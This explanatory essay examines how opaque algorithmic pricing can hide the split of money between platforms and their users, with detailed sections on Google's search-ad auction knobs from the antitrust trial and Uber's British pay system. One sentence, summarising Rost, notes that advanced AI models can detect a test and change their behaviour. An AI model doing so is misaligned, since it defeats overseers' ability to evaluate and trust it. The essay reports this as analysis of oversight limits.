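# How Opaque Machine-Learning Systems Can Hide Who Gains and Who Loses on Digital Platforms

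## What makes an automated decision opaque, and what a platform can gain from it

Digital platforms are businesses that bring groups of people together and earn money from the dealings between them. Marketplaces connect shoppers with sellers, ride-hailing apps connect passengers with drivers, and search engines and social networks connect readers with advertisers. The company that runs a platform, the platform owner, makes a huge number of small decisions, such as which product to list first, what to offer a driver for a trip, and what to charge for an advertisement. Large platform owners now leave many of these decisions to software that derives its own rules from past data. Users, whether they buy, sell, drive or advertise, usually see the result and little else.

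Researchers call a decision opaque when the people affected by it cannot tell how or why the company reached it. Most early writing on opacity dealt with fairness, such as whether a credit score treated some groups worse than others. Opacity also matters economically, because a platform owner often decides how to divide the money in a transaction and may be the only party who can see the division.

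### How a learned system turns data into a decision

In an ordinary program, a person writes the rule, such as "charge $3 plus $2 a kilometre". In machine learning, engineers supply examples and a procedure for finding a rule that fits them.

Suppose a company runs an app for booking cleaners and wants to predict whether a particular cleaner will accept a job. Engineers first choose the features, the measurable facts that go into the calculation: the distance to the job, the hour, the pay on offer, how often she has refused similar offers. Each feature has a weight, a number that sets how strongly it pushes the result up or down. The simplest models multiply each feature by its weight and add up the products:

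score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the features and the w's are the weights, and a high score means that she will probably accept.

The software sets the weights itself during training. It starts from arbitrary values, predicts the outcomes of many past offers, measures the error, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this until the error stops falling. A neural network is trained the same way but stacks many such weighted sums in layers, each feeding the next, so a single feature can affect the outcome along thousands of paths.

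The objective is the quantity that engineers build or tune a system to increase. A platform often has one objective for prediction and another for the decision that follows, and the second matters more for users. Suppose the customer is paying $20, and the model predicts that the cleaner will accept $15 nine times in ten and $13 eight times in ten. A company that wants to fill the most jobs offers $15. A company that wants to keep the most money offers $13, because it then keeps an average of $5.60 per offer (0.8 × $7) instead of $4.50 (0.9 × $5). Both companies use the same features, weights and predictions.

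### Burrell's three forms of opacity

Later work on opacity usually starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"*, which separates several problems that people had been calling "opacity".

One form of opacity is secrecy, where the owner deliberately hides how the system works to protect an advantage over competitors or to stop people from gaming it. Burrell allowed that some firms might have worse motives, such as avoiding regulation. Another form is technical illiteracy. Reading code is a specialist skill, so most people would learn nothing from the code even if the company published it. The third form, inscrutability, is a barrier even to specialists, because the calculations inside a learned model do not match human ways of reasoning. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a work on AI in medicine, calls this "cognitive mismatch".

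Burrell demonstrated inscrutability with two small systems. The first was a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. It takes in the brightness of each pixel in a small image and outputs one of ten digits, with a "hidden" layer of calculations in between. Burrell displayed the weights of each hidden unit as a picture. The pictures showed irregular patches of light and dark that matched no shape a person would name, such as the closed loops and open curves that distinguish an 8 from a 3. The network still recognised digits well. Training had adjusted the weights only to get the digits right, and nothing in the procedure favoured human concepts.

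Burrell's other example, a spam filter, is more telling because the model is so simple. The filter notes which words an email contains, ignores their order, and adds up one weight for each word. The word "our" had a weight of about 0.50, strongly in the direction of spam. Burrell considered the familiar fraud in which a stranger asks for help in moving a fortune out of Nigeria. A human reader recognises it at once from the improbable fortune and the appeal for trust. The filter gave "Nigeria" a weight of about −0.002, which is almost zero and points slightly towards legitimate mail. A person can read every weight and see how the sum produces a verdict, but the weights do not provide a reason that a person would give. Burrell warned that a short list of the words with the largest weights would be an incomplete explanation and could give false reassurance.

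She proposed remedies for each form of opacity. She suggested countering secrecy by disclosing the code to the public or to a trusted auditor who keeps it confidential. To counter technical illiteracy, she proposed teaching programming more widely and having journalists who can read code. Neither approach helps much with inscrutability, so she suggested keeping inscrutable models out of some critical decisions, building simpler models with fewer features, and testing the results for unfairness without trying to follow the calculation.

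Burrell wrote about classification, and her main concern was discrimination. She did not argue that companies use opaque models to keep a larger share of the money, or explain how the gains from a transaction are divided. She came closest in a passage on how classification can leave people with loans on unfavourable terms. Such borrowers pay more and their lenders collect more, but she did not pursue the point.

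In *The Black Box Society*, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2015) described three ways in which finance and internet companies keep outsiders from understanding them. "Real" secrecy is a physical or technical barrier, such as a password. Legal secrecy obliges people who know something to keep quiet about it. Obfuscation is concealment after secrecy has failed, as when a firm answers a request for information with 30 million pages of documents. Pasquale defined the resulting opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility". He argued that if outsiders fail to understand a market because companies prefer it that way, the failure can be remedied and is no reason to leave the market alone.

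On this view, Burrell's inscrutability would hardly count as opacity, since nobody may be able to fix it. Pasquale thought complexity mattered less than secrecy in technology companies, whose engineers work with a closed body of data under their own control. He wrote that before very large neural networks became common, and his claim now describes the models less well. It holds up better for the money, as the arithmetic below shows.

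### Opaque to whom

Later typologies mostly classify opacity by who lacks an explanation. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so the same system can be opaque to a customer and clear to an engineer. Opacity is "shallow" when a bank tells an applicant that the system has decided, although the bank's staff could find out why. It is "standard" when the analysts do not know either, and "deep" when no analyst could possibly know. Müller counts Burrell's general description of opacity, in which people have little idea how or why an algorithm classified them, as only the shallow case. In disputes over money, shallow opacity deserves the most attention, because the party that could explain the decision may also gain from leaving it unexplained.

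*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates prediction opacity, which concerns the finished model, from learning opacity, which concerns the process that produced it. It argues that learning opacity remains even with full access to that process. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) surveys similar distinctions drawn by the philosopher Florian Boge and the computer scientist Anders Søgaard. A seller encounters prediction opacity when asking why a product fell to the second page today, and learning opacity when asking why the system came to rank products like it so low. An engineer might be able to partly answer the first question but not the second.

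The line between technical illiteracy and inscrutability is also blurred. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a competent expert may understand every kind of step in a model and still be unable to work through it, because it has too many weights. Teaching more people to code does not solve that problem.

These distinctions matter mainly for the choice of remedy. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) separates "accidental" opacity, which comes from avoidable causes such as poor documentation or institutional secrecy, from opacity inherent in complex models. It recommends reducing the first kind and carefully managing the second. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, extends Burrell's typology to public oversight and orders six arrangements by how far the AI system's abilities exceed those of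 its overseers. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is at the low end. It is a fairly simple statistical model protected as a trade secret, and Rost thinks forced disclosure would deal with most of the problem. Disclosure stops working at the high end, where advanced models can detect a test and change their behaviour. A single analyst made the ratings, and Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis. A platform's pricing system may contain a model much harder to understand than COMPAS, but the platform could disclose the amounts of money that pass through the system as easily as any trade secret.

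### Surplus, take rate and objective

A transaction takes place when the buyer values something at more than it costs the seller to provide. The difference is the surplus, and the buyer, the seller and the platform owner divide it among them. Write v for the most the buyer would pay, p for the price she does pay, w for what the seller receives and c for the least the seller would accept. Then

(v − p) + (p − w) + (w − c) = v − c

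The bracketed terms are the shares of the buyer, the platform owner and the seller. The price and the seller's pay cancel out in the total, so they change how the surplus is divided but not its size, as long as the transaction still happens. The take rate is the share of the customer's payment that the platform keeps, (p − w)/p. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) puts the typical charge at 10–30% of the transaction's value and notes that raising this charge moves surplus from sellers to platforms.

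Take the cleaning job again. The customer would have paid up to $26 and the cleaner would have worked for $11.

| | Cleaner receives $15 | Cleaner receives $13 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's share (pays $20) | $6 | $6 |
| Platform owner's share, before its running costs | $5 | $7 |
| Cleaner's share | $4 | $2 |
| Total surplus | $15 | $15 |
| Take rate | 25% | 35% |

The customer notices no difference between the two columns, and the cleaner sees only her own pay. With a published commission of 25%, she could work out from her $15 that the customer paid $20 and the company kept $5. She can't do this under dynamic pricing, in which the company recalculates prices or pay for each transaction from current data. An offer of $13 might be 75% of $17.33 or 65% of $20.

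The platform owner records both p and w for every job. It cannot observe v and c directly but can estimate them from what people have accepted and refused. *OpenCourier* (2025) describes the same imbalance in delivery work, where platforms know far more than workers about how the software allocates tasks and the company sets fees. Pasquale compares this imbalance to a one-way mirror.

The platform owner also chooses the objective. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) models this choice as a weight ω on the platform owner's profit and 1 − ω on the combined gains of sellers and consumers. With ω at one half, fees and advertising charges cancel out because they only move money from one party to another, and the objective amounts to maximizing total surplus. The two columns of the table then score the same, $7.50 each, so the objective does not favor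 the lower pay. With ω at 1, the columns score $5 and $7, so the objective favors the lower pay.

A profit-seeking company may still set ω below 1 if it needs to attract sellers and shoppers who could go elsewhere. How much a platform owner takes from its users therefore depends a good deal on how easily they can leave.

### The rule, the objective and the split

A platform owner can hide the rule (the features and weights that lead to a decision), the objective (what the system is meant to maximize), or the split (who ended up with how much). Disclosing one can leave the others hidden. A cleaning platform could publish all the weights of the model that predicts whether an offer will be accepted, without revealing that it picks the offer it expects to earn the most from. It could also keep the model secret but print the customer's payment on every cleaner's receipt, which would show the cleaner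 the split.

Even when the rule a model uses to set prices and pay is inscrutable, the company can calculate its share of a given job from its accounts by subtracting what it paid the worker from what the customer paid. If a cleaner cannot find out what the customer paid, the company is keeping that figure secret. People can usually find out the model's objective too, since somebody chose it. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues more generally that people can always understand software at the level of its design and operational goals, and that existing power structures turn systems into black boxes.

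An objective can favour the platform owner without anyone intending it, for instance if engineers tune a system for a neutral-sounding measure that happens to rise when pay falls. The platform's accounts don't show what users would have earned under a different system, so even the owner would need an experiment to find out.

Disclosing the rule does not reliably help users either. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) models a platform that sells two products. The shopper knows product B, which is worth θ to her. Product A earns the platform more commission and is worth 1 to her if it suits her and 0 if it does not. The platform owner can tell from its data whether A suits her, and it decides which product she sees first. Looking further takes time and effort, which she values at c. If she sees A first, she buys it whenever she thinks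 the chance that it suits her is above θ − c. For example, if θ is 0.6 and c is 0.2, she buys A at a 45% chance. A is then worth 0.45 to her on average, whereas she would have got 0.6 from B if it had come first.

When the ranking method is secret, the platform profits most by putting product A first every time, so its position gives the shopper no information. When shoppers understand the method, position does carry information, and the platform can design what it conveys. If A has a moderate chance of suiting the shopper, first place is a good sign about a product, and she is better off than under secrecy. If A probably does not suit her, first place counts against a product and encourages her to keep looking. Shoppers who find further searching too burdensome then lose, while others may gain or lose. The platform's profit rises with transparency. The benefit to shoppers disappears if the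 platform conveys its information through separate recommendations, because it then goes back to putting A first every time. This is a theoretical result for two products and one representative shopper, but it undermines the assumption that platforms always profit from opacity and users always benefit from its removal.

### Defences of opacity

Companies have real reasons to keep rules secret, and one is to stop people from gaming them. If spammers knew that the word "our" weighed 0.50, they would stop using it, and sellers who knew a ranking formula would write their listings to fit it. Pasquale accepts that secrecy is sometimes right, for example in screening for terrorists. Companies that have paid to develop a good model also don't want competitors to copy it, and trade secret law exists to protect such work. Pasquale also concedes that black boxes make ordinary transactions faster, and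 that customers would probably end up paying for his reforms.

Secrecy also makes experiments easier. A company that has never promised its users a fixed formula can try a new one on a small group for a week and keep it if it works, without renegotiating anything. Customers may get shorter waits or better matches as a result. An essay on an LSE blog discusses another defence of secrecy in connection with Pasquale's book, that the algorithms are too complex for transparency to be a realistic goal.

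Most of these arguments justify keeping the rule secret, but they give much less reason to hide how the customer's payment is split. A cleaner who learns that the customer paid $20 cannot use the figure to trick the system. She could use it to bargain or to offer the customer a private deal, and a rival platform could use it to undercut the commission. The company therefore has commercial reasons to hide the figure, but it is not obvious that anyone else does. Easy experiments can also harm workers, because a test that can find a better match can equally find the lowest pay that people will accept.

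None of this shows that a platform owner that hides the split takes more than it would if the split were public. Defenders of ranking systems say the results reflect a company's good-faith judgement, while critics say they disguise self-interest. Pasquale complains that nobody outside the company can tell which is true while the method stays secret.

### Seeing a system and holding it to account

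In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue that people who can see how a system works may still be unable to control it, though calls for openness tend to assume otherwise. They list ten limits of transparency as an ideal, several of which apply directly to platforms. Disclosure achieves little when those it exposes are powerful enough to ignore the embarrassment. It also leaves individuals to find, read and interpret the information, and they may have neither the time nor the training. A company can release so much material that the important part is lost in it. Platform software also changes constantly, so the code a company publishes today may be out of date by next month. Ananny and Crawford also mention that engineers with total access to image-recognition systems that mislabelled Black people could not say precisely where the fault lay.

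They argue that reading the code may be necessary but is never enough, and that accountability requires looking at the whole arrangement of people, data, software and institutions. For a pay system, that would include the managers who set its targets, the contract that lets the company change the formula, and whoever hears complaints. *Transparent to whom* adds that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to question what they are shown. Legal rights to an explanation and outside audits are both attempts to create such an audience.

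The split of a payment between worker and platform is the easiest information for a lay audience to understand. A cleaner needs no training to compare the $20 the customer paid with the $13 she received. She would still need a regulator, a court, a union or a competing platform to do anything about it.

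## Google's search advertising auction

A business that advertises on Google's search pages can see more than the cleaner can. It knows what it paid for each click and has some idea what a click is worth, so it can estimate its own share of the surplus. Google sells the space itself, so it has no third party's pay to hide. But when the price of a click changes, the advertiser cannot see why. A rival may have bid more, or Google may have changed how it calculates the price.

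A court has read Google's internal documents. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020 under the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, and a second group of states sued that December. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. It did so through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and in browsers. Judge Mehta treated Google's pricing methods as a sign of monopoly power, since Google had raised its prices and kept its customers, but he did not hold that the methods themselves broke the law.

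### How the auction sets a price

When someone searches, Google holds an auction among the advertisers whose keywords, the search terms they have chosen to bid on, fit the query. A bid is the most an advertiser will pay for one click. Google does not rank ads by bid alone, because an ad that nobody clicks earns nothing. It ranks them by a score called LTV, for long-term value, which in simplified form is

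LTV = bid × pCTR − β

The term pCTR is the predicted click-through rate, the probability that the searcher will click on the ad, as estimated by a model trained on past clicks. The last term, β, is a deduction for the ad's negative effect on users, and it is larger for poor ads.

The ad with the highest score takes the top position. In a second-price auction the winner pays only what it needed to beat the runner-up, and Google applies that principle to the scores. If A beats B, A pays for each click

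price = (B's LTV + A's β) ÷ A's pCTR

Suppose β is zero for advertisers A and B. A bids $5 and has a pCTR of 0.20, for a score of 1.00. B bids $4 and has a pCTR of 0.10, for a score of 0.40. A wins and pays 0.40 ÷ 0.20 = $2 a click, because a $2 bid would have been just enough to match B's score.

Each time Google shows A's ad, it expects to earn the price times the probability of a click, which is $2 × 0.20, or 40 cents. This equals B's score because A's own pCTR cancels out, so Google's expected income from the top position depends on the runner-up's score. Google calculates that score and can change the calculation, so it can influence the price, although an advertiser that knows the second-price rule will naturally assume that its rivals set it.

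### Three pricing knobs

Google staff called the adjustable parts of the auction knobs, levers or tunings. Judge Mehta's findings cover three: squashing, format pricing and a randomised form of the auction. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Closing Statement*, the slides for the end of the trial, quotes many of the internal documents on these knobs. Government lawyers chose the quotations to win the case, and most are a sentence or two from longer discussions, so they are better evidence of what some employees thought than of what the company decided. The testimony in the slides is stronger evidence because Google executives gave it under oath.

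Squashing raises an ad's score according to how far its pCTR falls below the highest pCTR in the auction. Suppose that Google raises B's pCTR from 0.10 to 0.15 for the ranking, and that a click is worth $5 to A.

| | Without squashing | With squashing |
|---|---|---|
| A's score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B's pCTR in the formula | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| B's score | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Winner | A | A |
| A pays per click | $2 | $3 |
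| A's share of the surplus per click | $3 | $2 |

The ads, the bids and the searcher are the same in both columns. A's price rises by half because Google raised B's pCTR by half. The extra dollar goes to Google, and B gets nothing. Dischler, the vice president who ran Google Ads, agreed at trial that the winner pays more on average after squashing.

Squashing can also change who wins. If B bids $6, its unadjusted score is 0.60. Raising its pCTR to 0.15 takes the score to 0.90, and A pays $4.50. Raising it to 0.18 takes the score to 1.08, and B wins. Google then shows an ad worth 60 cents a showing to its advertiser instead of one worth $1. Google gains the most when the runner-up's score is just below the winner's, but if it applies one formula to millions of auctions, some runners-up will win. Michael Whinston, an MIT economist who testified for the government, said that Google accepted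 this inefficiency because squashing extracted more from the top advertiser. In 2018 Google staff described one option as a way to "rank ads sub-optimally in exchange for more revenue".

Through format pricing, Google charged more for text ads with extras, such as additional links to the advertiser's site, that made the ads larger and more likely to attract clicks. Google staff admitted in 2017 that for the top ad they had "no way to say what formats should cost". They also called format pricing their "best knob to engender large price increases". Dischler agreed that the typical advertiser paid more after one format pricing launch, codenamed Momiji.

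Around 2019 Google introduced the randomised generalised second-price auction, or rGSP, in which it sometimes swaps two ads at random. A swap is more likely the closer the ads' scores are, which gives advertisers a reason to bid more. Without random swaps, B would not win the top position by raising its bid from $4 to $6, because its score of 0.60 would still trail A's 1.00. With them, the higher score gives B a better chance of the top position. If the price rule is otherwise the same, B's higher bid also raises A's price from $2 to $3. A has a reason to raise its own bid too, to make a swap with B less likely. Unlike squashing, in which Google raised B's score itself, rGSP gives B a reason to raise its own score. Mark Israel, an economist who testified for Google, agreed that rGSP encourages advertisers who value the top position highly to bid more.

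An advertiser could escape some of the cost of format pricing by leaving out the extras. Google staff listed this as a drawback in 2019 and noted that rGSP avoided it. Adam Juda, a Google vice president, agreed that everyone who enters the auction is subject to rGSP. When someone at Google asked whether the random swaps improved ad quality, the answer was that Google had not seen an improvement.

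### Price rises that stuck

Google tested how advertisers would respond to higher prices by artificially raising or lowering prices and measuring the effect on revenue. Its staff called the share of a price rise that Google kept as revenue "stickage". Stickage was roughly 50%, so a 10% price rise increased revenue by about 5%. Revenue is price times clicks, so advertisers must have bought about 4.5% fewer clicks (1.05 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.955). A seller with close competitors would expect to lose far more sales.

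Judge Mehta found that rGSP raised prices by about 5 to 6%. Dischler testified that some launches had raised the typical advertiser's price by 5%. He thought a rise of 10% on some queries was possible, and he accepted that Google would keep enough advertisers to profit from a rise of 15%. After squashing, Google still showed the same ads on about 95% of queries, so squashing usually changed the price without changing what users saw.

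It is less clear how much these knobs raised prices over the years. Government lawyers presented an index in which the cost of a click on Google's search ads more than doubled between 2013 and 2021. Israel agreed that nominal prices had risen on average, but said how much depended on the index. According to AdExchanger's *Noteworthy Nuggets From The 286 Page Search Antitrust Ruling Against Google*, Google's advertising revenue rose from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to over $146 billion in 2021. Much of that increase could have come from more searches and more ads, but Google's staff reported in 2018 that revenue per thousand searches had become the main source of growth, making up for a shrinking contribution from the number of searches.

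The documents also describe the objective unusually openly. Employees discussing a price rise on mobile ads in 2017 suggested that the ideal price was "1 penny less than the breaking point", and estimated that advertisers were paying at least 20% less than they would be willing to. At that ideal price, the advertiser would keep a penny of surplus. This was one remark in one discussion, and nobody has shown that Google set prices that way. A 2019 episode is closer to actual practice. Google's search revenue was running behind plan, staff declared a "code yellow", and Dischler wrote of "shaking the cushions on launches" to find more. He testified that he had wanted to be creative so that Google could try to meet its quarterly target.

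### Keeping a rise inside the noise

Advertisers' prices on Google vary from week to week. In 2017 Google staff noted that, weighted by spending, half of advertisers saw a change of more than 10%. They concluded that a 10% rise was "believed to be safe", and one wrote, "We've launched things at 15% and heard nothing." An advertiser whose price often moves by 10% in either direction will not notice a lasting 5% rise without a great many observations.

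The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies, issued in September, repeats Judge Mehta's earlier finding that Google deliberately hid price increases by raising prices in steps, so that advertisers would mistake them for the auction's ordinary fluctuations. When staff discussed randomisation in 2018, they listed as an advantage that it let Google raise prices "in small increments over time (AKA 'inflation')". They also wrote that Google could explain randomisation to advertisers, but "we don't want to have to say 'we randomize'", because it would cause "perception problems".

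Google also withheld information from some of its own employees. In 2017, the people behind one change planned "no proactive communication" about it and decided not to give the sales team a list of the advertisers it would affect. If an advertiser had called about a higher bill, the sales staff would not have known whether the change was the cause.

Advertisers attributed 85% of price shifts to their own decisions, their competitors or the season. These are sensible guesses for anyone who knows how a second-price auction works, since bids and competition do move prices, but they leave out Google, which runs the auction.

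How much Google earned by hiding price increases is less clear. In a long-running experiment that Google staff discussed in 2019, advertisers could detect the price rise, and Google still kept about as much of the extra spending as it had in six-week tests. If revenue holds up even when customers notice, they probably have no good alternative. Joshua Lowcock, then global chief media officer of the advertising group IPG, testified that he would not advise clients to move their money if Google's text ads became 5% more expensive, and that clients had stayed as prices rose. Google staff thought Japan was different. They wrote in 2017 that advertisers there split their search budgets between Google and Yahoo Japan, and that this reduced the pressure in Google's auctions.

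All this suggests that Google could have raised prices openly and kept most of the money. But Judge Mehta also found that the only apparent limits on its prices were "potential advertiser outcry and bad publicity". Advertisers do not protest price increases they have not noticed, so hiding the increases weakened these limits.

### Google's explanation

Google's witnesses described the price changes as a matter of fairness. Juda said he would speak less of raising prices than of finding "better prices or more fair prices", though the new prices were higher. By this reasoning, Google had made its ads more useful and was entitled to share in the value it had created. The reasoning is sound within limits. If better targeting raises the value of a click to advertiser A from $5 to $6, and Google raises the price from $2 to $2.50, A's gain per click still grows from $3 to $3.50.

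Some of the evidence supports Google here. One stated purpose of squashing in 2017 was to win back revenue lost through changes that "create value for our users and advertisers, but reduce revenue for Google". For example, a better click model might cut B's pCTR from 0.10 to 0.08, which would lower A's price to $1.60. If Google then used squashing to raise the price back to $2, A would be no worse off than before the improvement. Nobody measured well whether Google raised prices further than that. From early 2018 its auction team tried to track "excess CPC", the part of the cost per click that quality did not justify, but Google paused the project in late 2019. Israel described excess CPC as an attempt at something like a quality-adjusted price, and acknowledged that he had not done his own statistical study.

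Google also said that squashing helped smaller advertisers compete by lifting the scores of ads with a lower pCTR. It did lift those scores, but it rarely changed which ads appeared, so smaller advertisers seldom gained a place and their stronger scores mostly raised the winner's price.

Judge Mehta did not accept that quality explained the rises. The U.S. Department of Justice's slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, quote his conclusion that Google had "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level". The trial evidence also showed that Google did not regularly compare its prices with those of other sellers. When Judge Mehta asked Juda whether the algorithm took account of what advertising cost on other platforms, Juda said it did not, and that Google would not know that cost with enough confidence.

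### Broader matching and thinner reports

Google also changed which auctions an advertiser entered. Until 2014, advertisers could limit their ads to searches that matched their keywords exactly or with minor grammatical variations. Google then removed that option and matched keywords to a wider range of searches. This brought more advertisers into each auction, which tends to produce a stronger runner-up. Suppose A is the only bidder for a query and pays the minimum price of 50 cents. If Google's matching software brings in B, A pays $2.

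Broad matching can help advertisers by finding customers that nobody thought to bid for, and some of B's new clicks will be worth having. However, advertisers lost the ability to refuse it. They could still exclude searches by naming them as "negative keywords", but they had to know which searches to name.

Google gives advertisers search query reports, which list the searches that triggered an ad and show how the ad performed. In 2020 Google reduced the information it gave about searches that produced few clicks, citing privacy. Kinshuk Jerath, a marketing professor at Columbia University who testified for the government, said that advertisers could no longer see which searches accounted for 20% of their spending on Google. He compared this to a supermarket that will not tell customers what they have bought.

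Government lawyers called Google's privacy reason for changing the reports a pretext, since Google had always anonymised and aggregated the data, according to a message they quoted. Searches can contain sensitive information, though, and rare ones are easier to trace to a person. Judge Mehta thought the change to the reports was small, but he saw it, like the end of exact matching, as the conduct of a company that did not need to worry about what its advertisers wanted. The two changes also reinforced each other, since Google was entering advertisers in more auctions while telling them less about which ones.

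### Secrecy and inscrutability in the auction

The model that predicts clicks is probably inscrutable in Burrell's sense, so even an engineer may be unable to say why B's pCTR came out at 0.10 instead of 0.12. But the knobs are not part of what the model learned. Squashing is an adjustment engineers chose to make to the model's predictions, and format pricing and rGSP are rules people wrote. In the worked example, the extra dollar comes entirely from the step that raises 0.10 to 0.15. Google could in principle calculate that increase by rerunning the auction without the step and comparing the two prices, without knowing how the model arrived at 0.10.

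The effect of rGSP is harder to trace in a single auction because bidders change their bids in response to it, and nobody knows what B would have bid under the old rule. Google instead used experiments, which measure the average effect of a change but don't explain any one price.

In 2016, after years of work on minimum prices, Google's staff wrote that "we still aren't able to say what an advertiser's value is". They could tell that a change moved surplus towards Google, but not how much surplus the advertiser had left. The cause was missing information rather than inscrutable software, since an advertiser's value for a click depends on its own margins and sales, which Google can only infer from behaviour.

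Technical illiteracy also explains little. Large advertisers employ specialists and agencies, and Lowcock, one of the witnesses who described the pricing as a "black box", ran media for one of the biggest agency groups. The specialists lacked information that Google had and chose not to give them. On the trial evidence, the pricing was opaque mainly because Google kept this information secret, and the complexity of the auction made the secrecy harder to notice. Advertisers could attribute a price rise to a crowded market because the market really was crowded and changeable.

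Some of the secrecy has a better justification. A cannot check its $3 price without knowing B's bid and pCTR, which B would not want A to have. So even if Google published the whole formula, advertisers could not audit their own bills. Disclosure can therefore achieve less in an auction than it can for a cleaner, whose receipt can show what the customer paid.

Inscrutability may also matter more in the future because many advertisers use autobidding, in which they set a goal and Google's software chooses each bid. Google's systems then produce both parts of B's score, the bid and the pCTR. If the price rises, the cause could be a rule that Google changed or a bidding system that learned to bid higher, and even people inside Google would find the two harder to tell apart.

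### The order to disclose auction changes

In September 2025 Judge Mehta ordered Google to disclose material changes to its text ad auctions, to stop the company from raising prices by secretly adjusting the auctions. Google had objected that the remedy was unnecessary and burdensome, and that it might expose trade secrets. A Google executive testified that reporting every change could mean thousands of disclosures a year. Judge Mehta accepted the point about burden and narrowed the order, saying the reporting rules should focus on "ad launches" and other changes that Google expects to raise the typical advertiser's price by more than some percentage.

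The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated December 5, does not set the percentage. It leaves the government and the states to propose which changes Google must report and how often, after hearing from a Technical Committee of five outside experts. The Justice Department, the second group of states and Google each pick one member, and those three choose the other two. Google must report each qualifying change to the committee, the government and the states, and either point to its public notice of the change or explain why the public need not know. The government and the states can challenge a disclosure they think inadequate. Google need not report experiments on a fraction of its traffic, but it must report any change to the auction that results from them.

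The order's effect will depend on the threshold. If it were 5%, four changes of 4% would each stay below it but together raise prices by 17% (1.04⁴ ≈ 1.17). Google's staff had already written approvingly of small steps, so the enforcers have good reason to ask for a cumulative limit. The term "typical advertiser" leaves another gap, because a change that raises one group's prices by 15% and lowers another's by 10% could leave the typical figure almost unchanged. Google will also make the forecast used to determine whether a change qualifies, so access to its experimental results is important to the committee.

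The judgment leaves plenty of room for delay. Judge Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), which accompanied the judgment, gave Google a broad right to object to how the enforcers carry it out. The parties assured him that they would bring him only the most important disputes, but he wrote that he was skeptical. Google's lawyer argued in court for one-year terms for committee members because he expected most of the work to come in the first year, PYMNTS reported, but auction reports will matter for all six years of the judgment. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studied the committee's task, warned that experience in Europe suggests Google has incentives to comply in form with designs that work poorly. Google has complained to the trial court that the enforcers are demanding unreasonable measures that exceed the remedies order, according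 to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Judge Mehta refused the enforcers' other requests on behalf of advertisers. They had asked for detailed data on every showing of every ad, including ads nobody clicked. He agreed that advertisers would benefit, but found no convincing evidence that the data would increase competition, and decided the gain was "not worth the squeeze". He also declined to bring back exact matching. Google had removed it more than ten years earlier, no advertiser testified that it still needed the option, and a Google executive argued that autobidding had largely replaced it. He rejected a third proposal, to let advertisers export all their data in real time, because it had no connection to anything he had found unlawful.

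An antitrust remedy has to restore competition, so information that only helps customers understand their bills does not qualify. The disclosure order qualified because the secret changes had helped Google earn monopoly profits. Jerath testified that advertisers build their bidding strategies around the auction's rules and respond when the rules change. With notice of a change, A could lower its bid on marginal keywords or move some spending to Microsoft's Bing. Lowering its bid would limit the damage whether or not a good rival exists. Moving spending would work only if Bing or a newcomer could offer enough searchers, and the judge had found that advertisers already divide their search budgets roughly in line with each search engine's share of users.

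### The appeals

Google and the enforcers have both appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the enforcers asked the court to uphold the monopoly ruling but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing search revenue with Apple and others. The states want to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly ruling. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argued in a filing covered in October by MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

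Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, so the appeals were still open in early December 2026. Google's duty to disclose auction changes depends on the finding that it illegally maintained a monopoly. If Google gets that finding overturned, the duty ends, and the company could again change the auction without telling advertisers.

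## Uber's pay algorithm in Britain

Uber sets both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay and keeps the difference, so drivers need to know the fare to work out Uber's share. British drivers could see the fare for years. In 2023 Uber began to calculate fares and pay separately, and the fares disappeared from drivers' weekly statements. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, recovered the missing fares from Uber's own records and measured how the split had changed.

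### From a fixed commission to two separate prices

In its early years in Britain, Uber charged by distance and time, added a surge price when demand was high, and kept a fixed percentage of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. Drivers could work out the fare from their pay and check it against the statement. At 25%, when the fare rose by £4, the driver earned £3 more, so drivers had little reason to object to higher fares.

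The arrangement began to change after the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage, not independent contractors. As part of its response, Uber had passengers pay it directly instead of paying the driver from early 2022, and told drivers that a service fee was "no longer suitable". That August it told them it could now use years of data to find a competitive price for each trip. Computer Weekly's *Uber introduces dynamic pricing algorithm in London* reported that Uber introduced the new system in London at the start of February 2023. Drivers' accounts suggest that it covered the whole country by the summer.

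Under this dynamic pricing, the take rate can differ from trip to trip. Uber tells drivers that there is "no longer a direct link" between what it charges passengers and what drivers earn. Drivers see their pay before accepting or refusing a trip, but they do not see the fare, and Uber bars them from asking the passenger. Before the ban, some drivers asked, and one told the researchers about a passenger who had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32.

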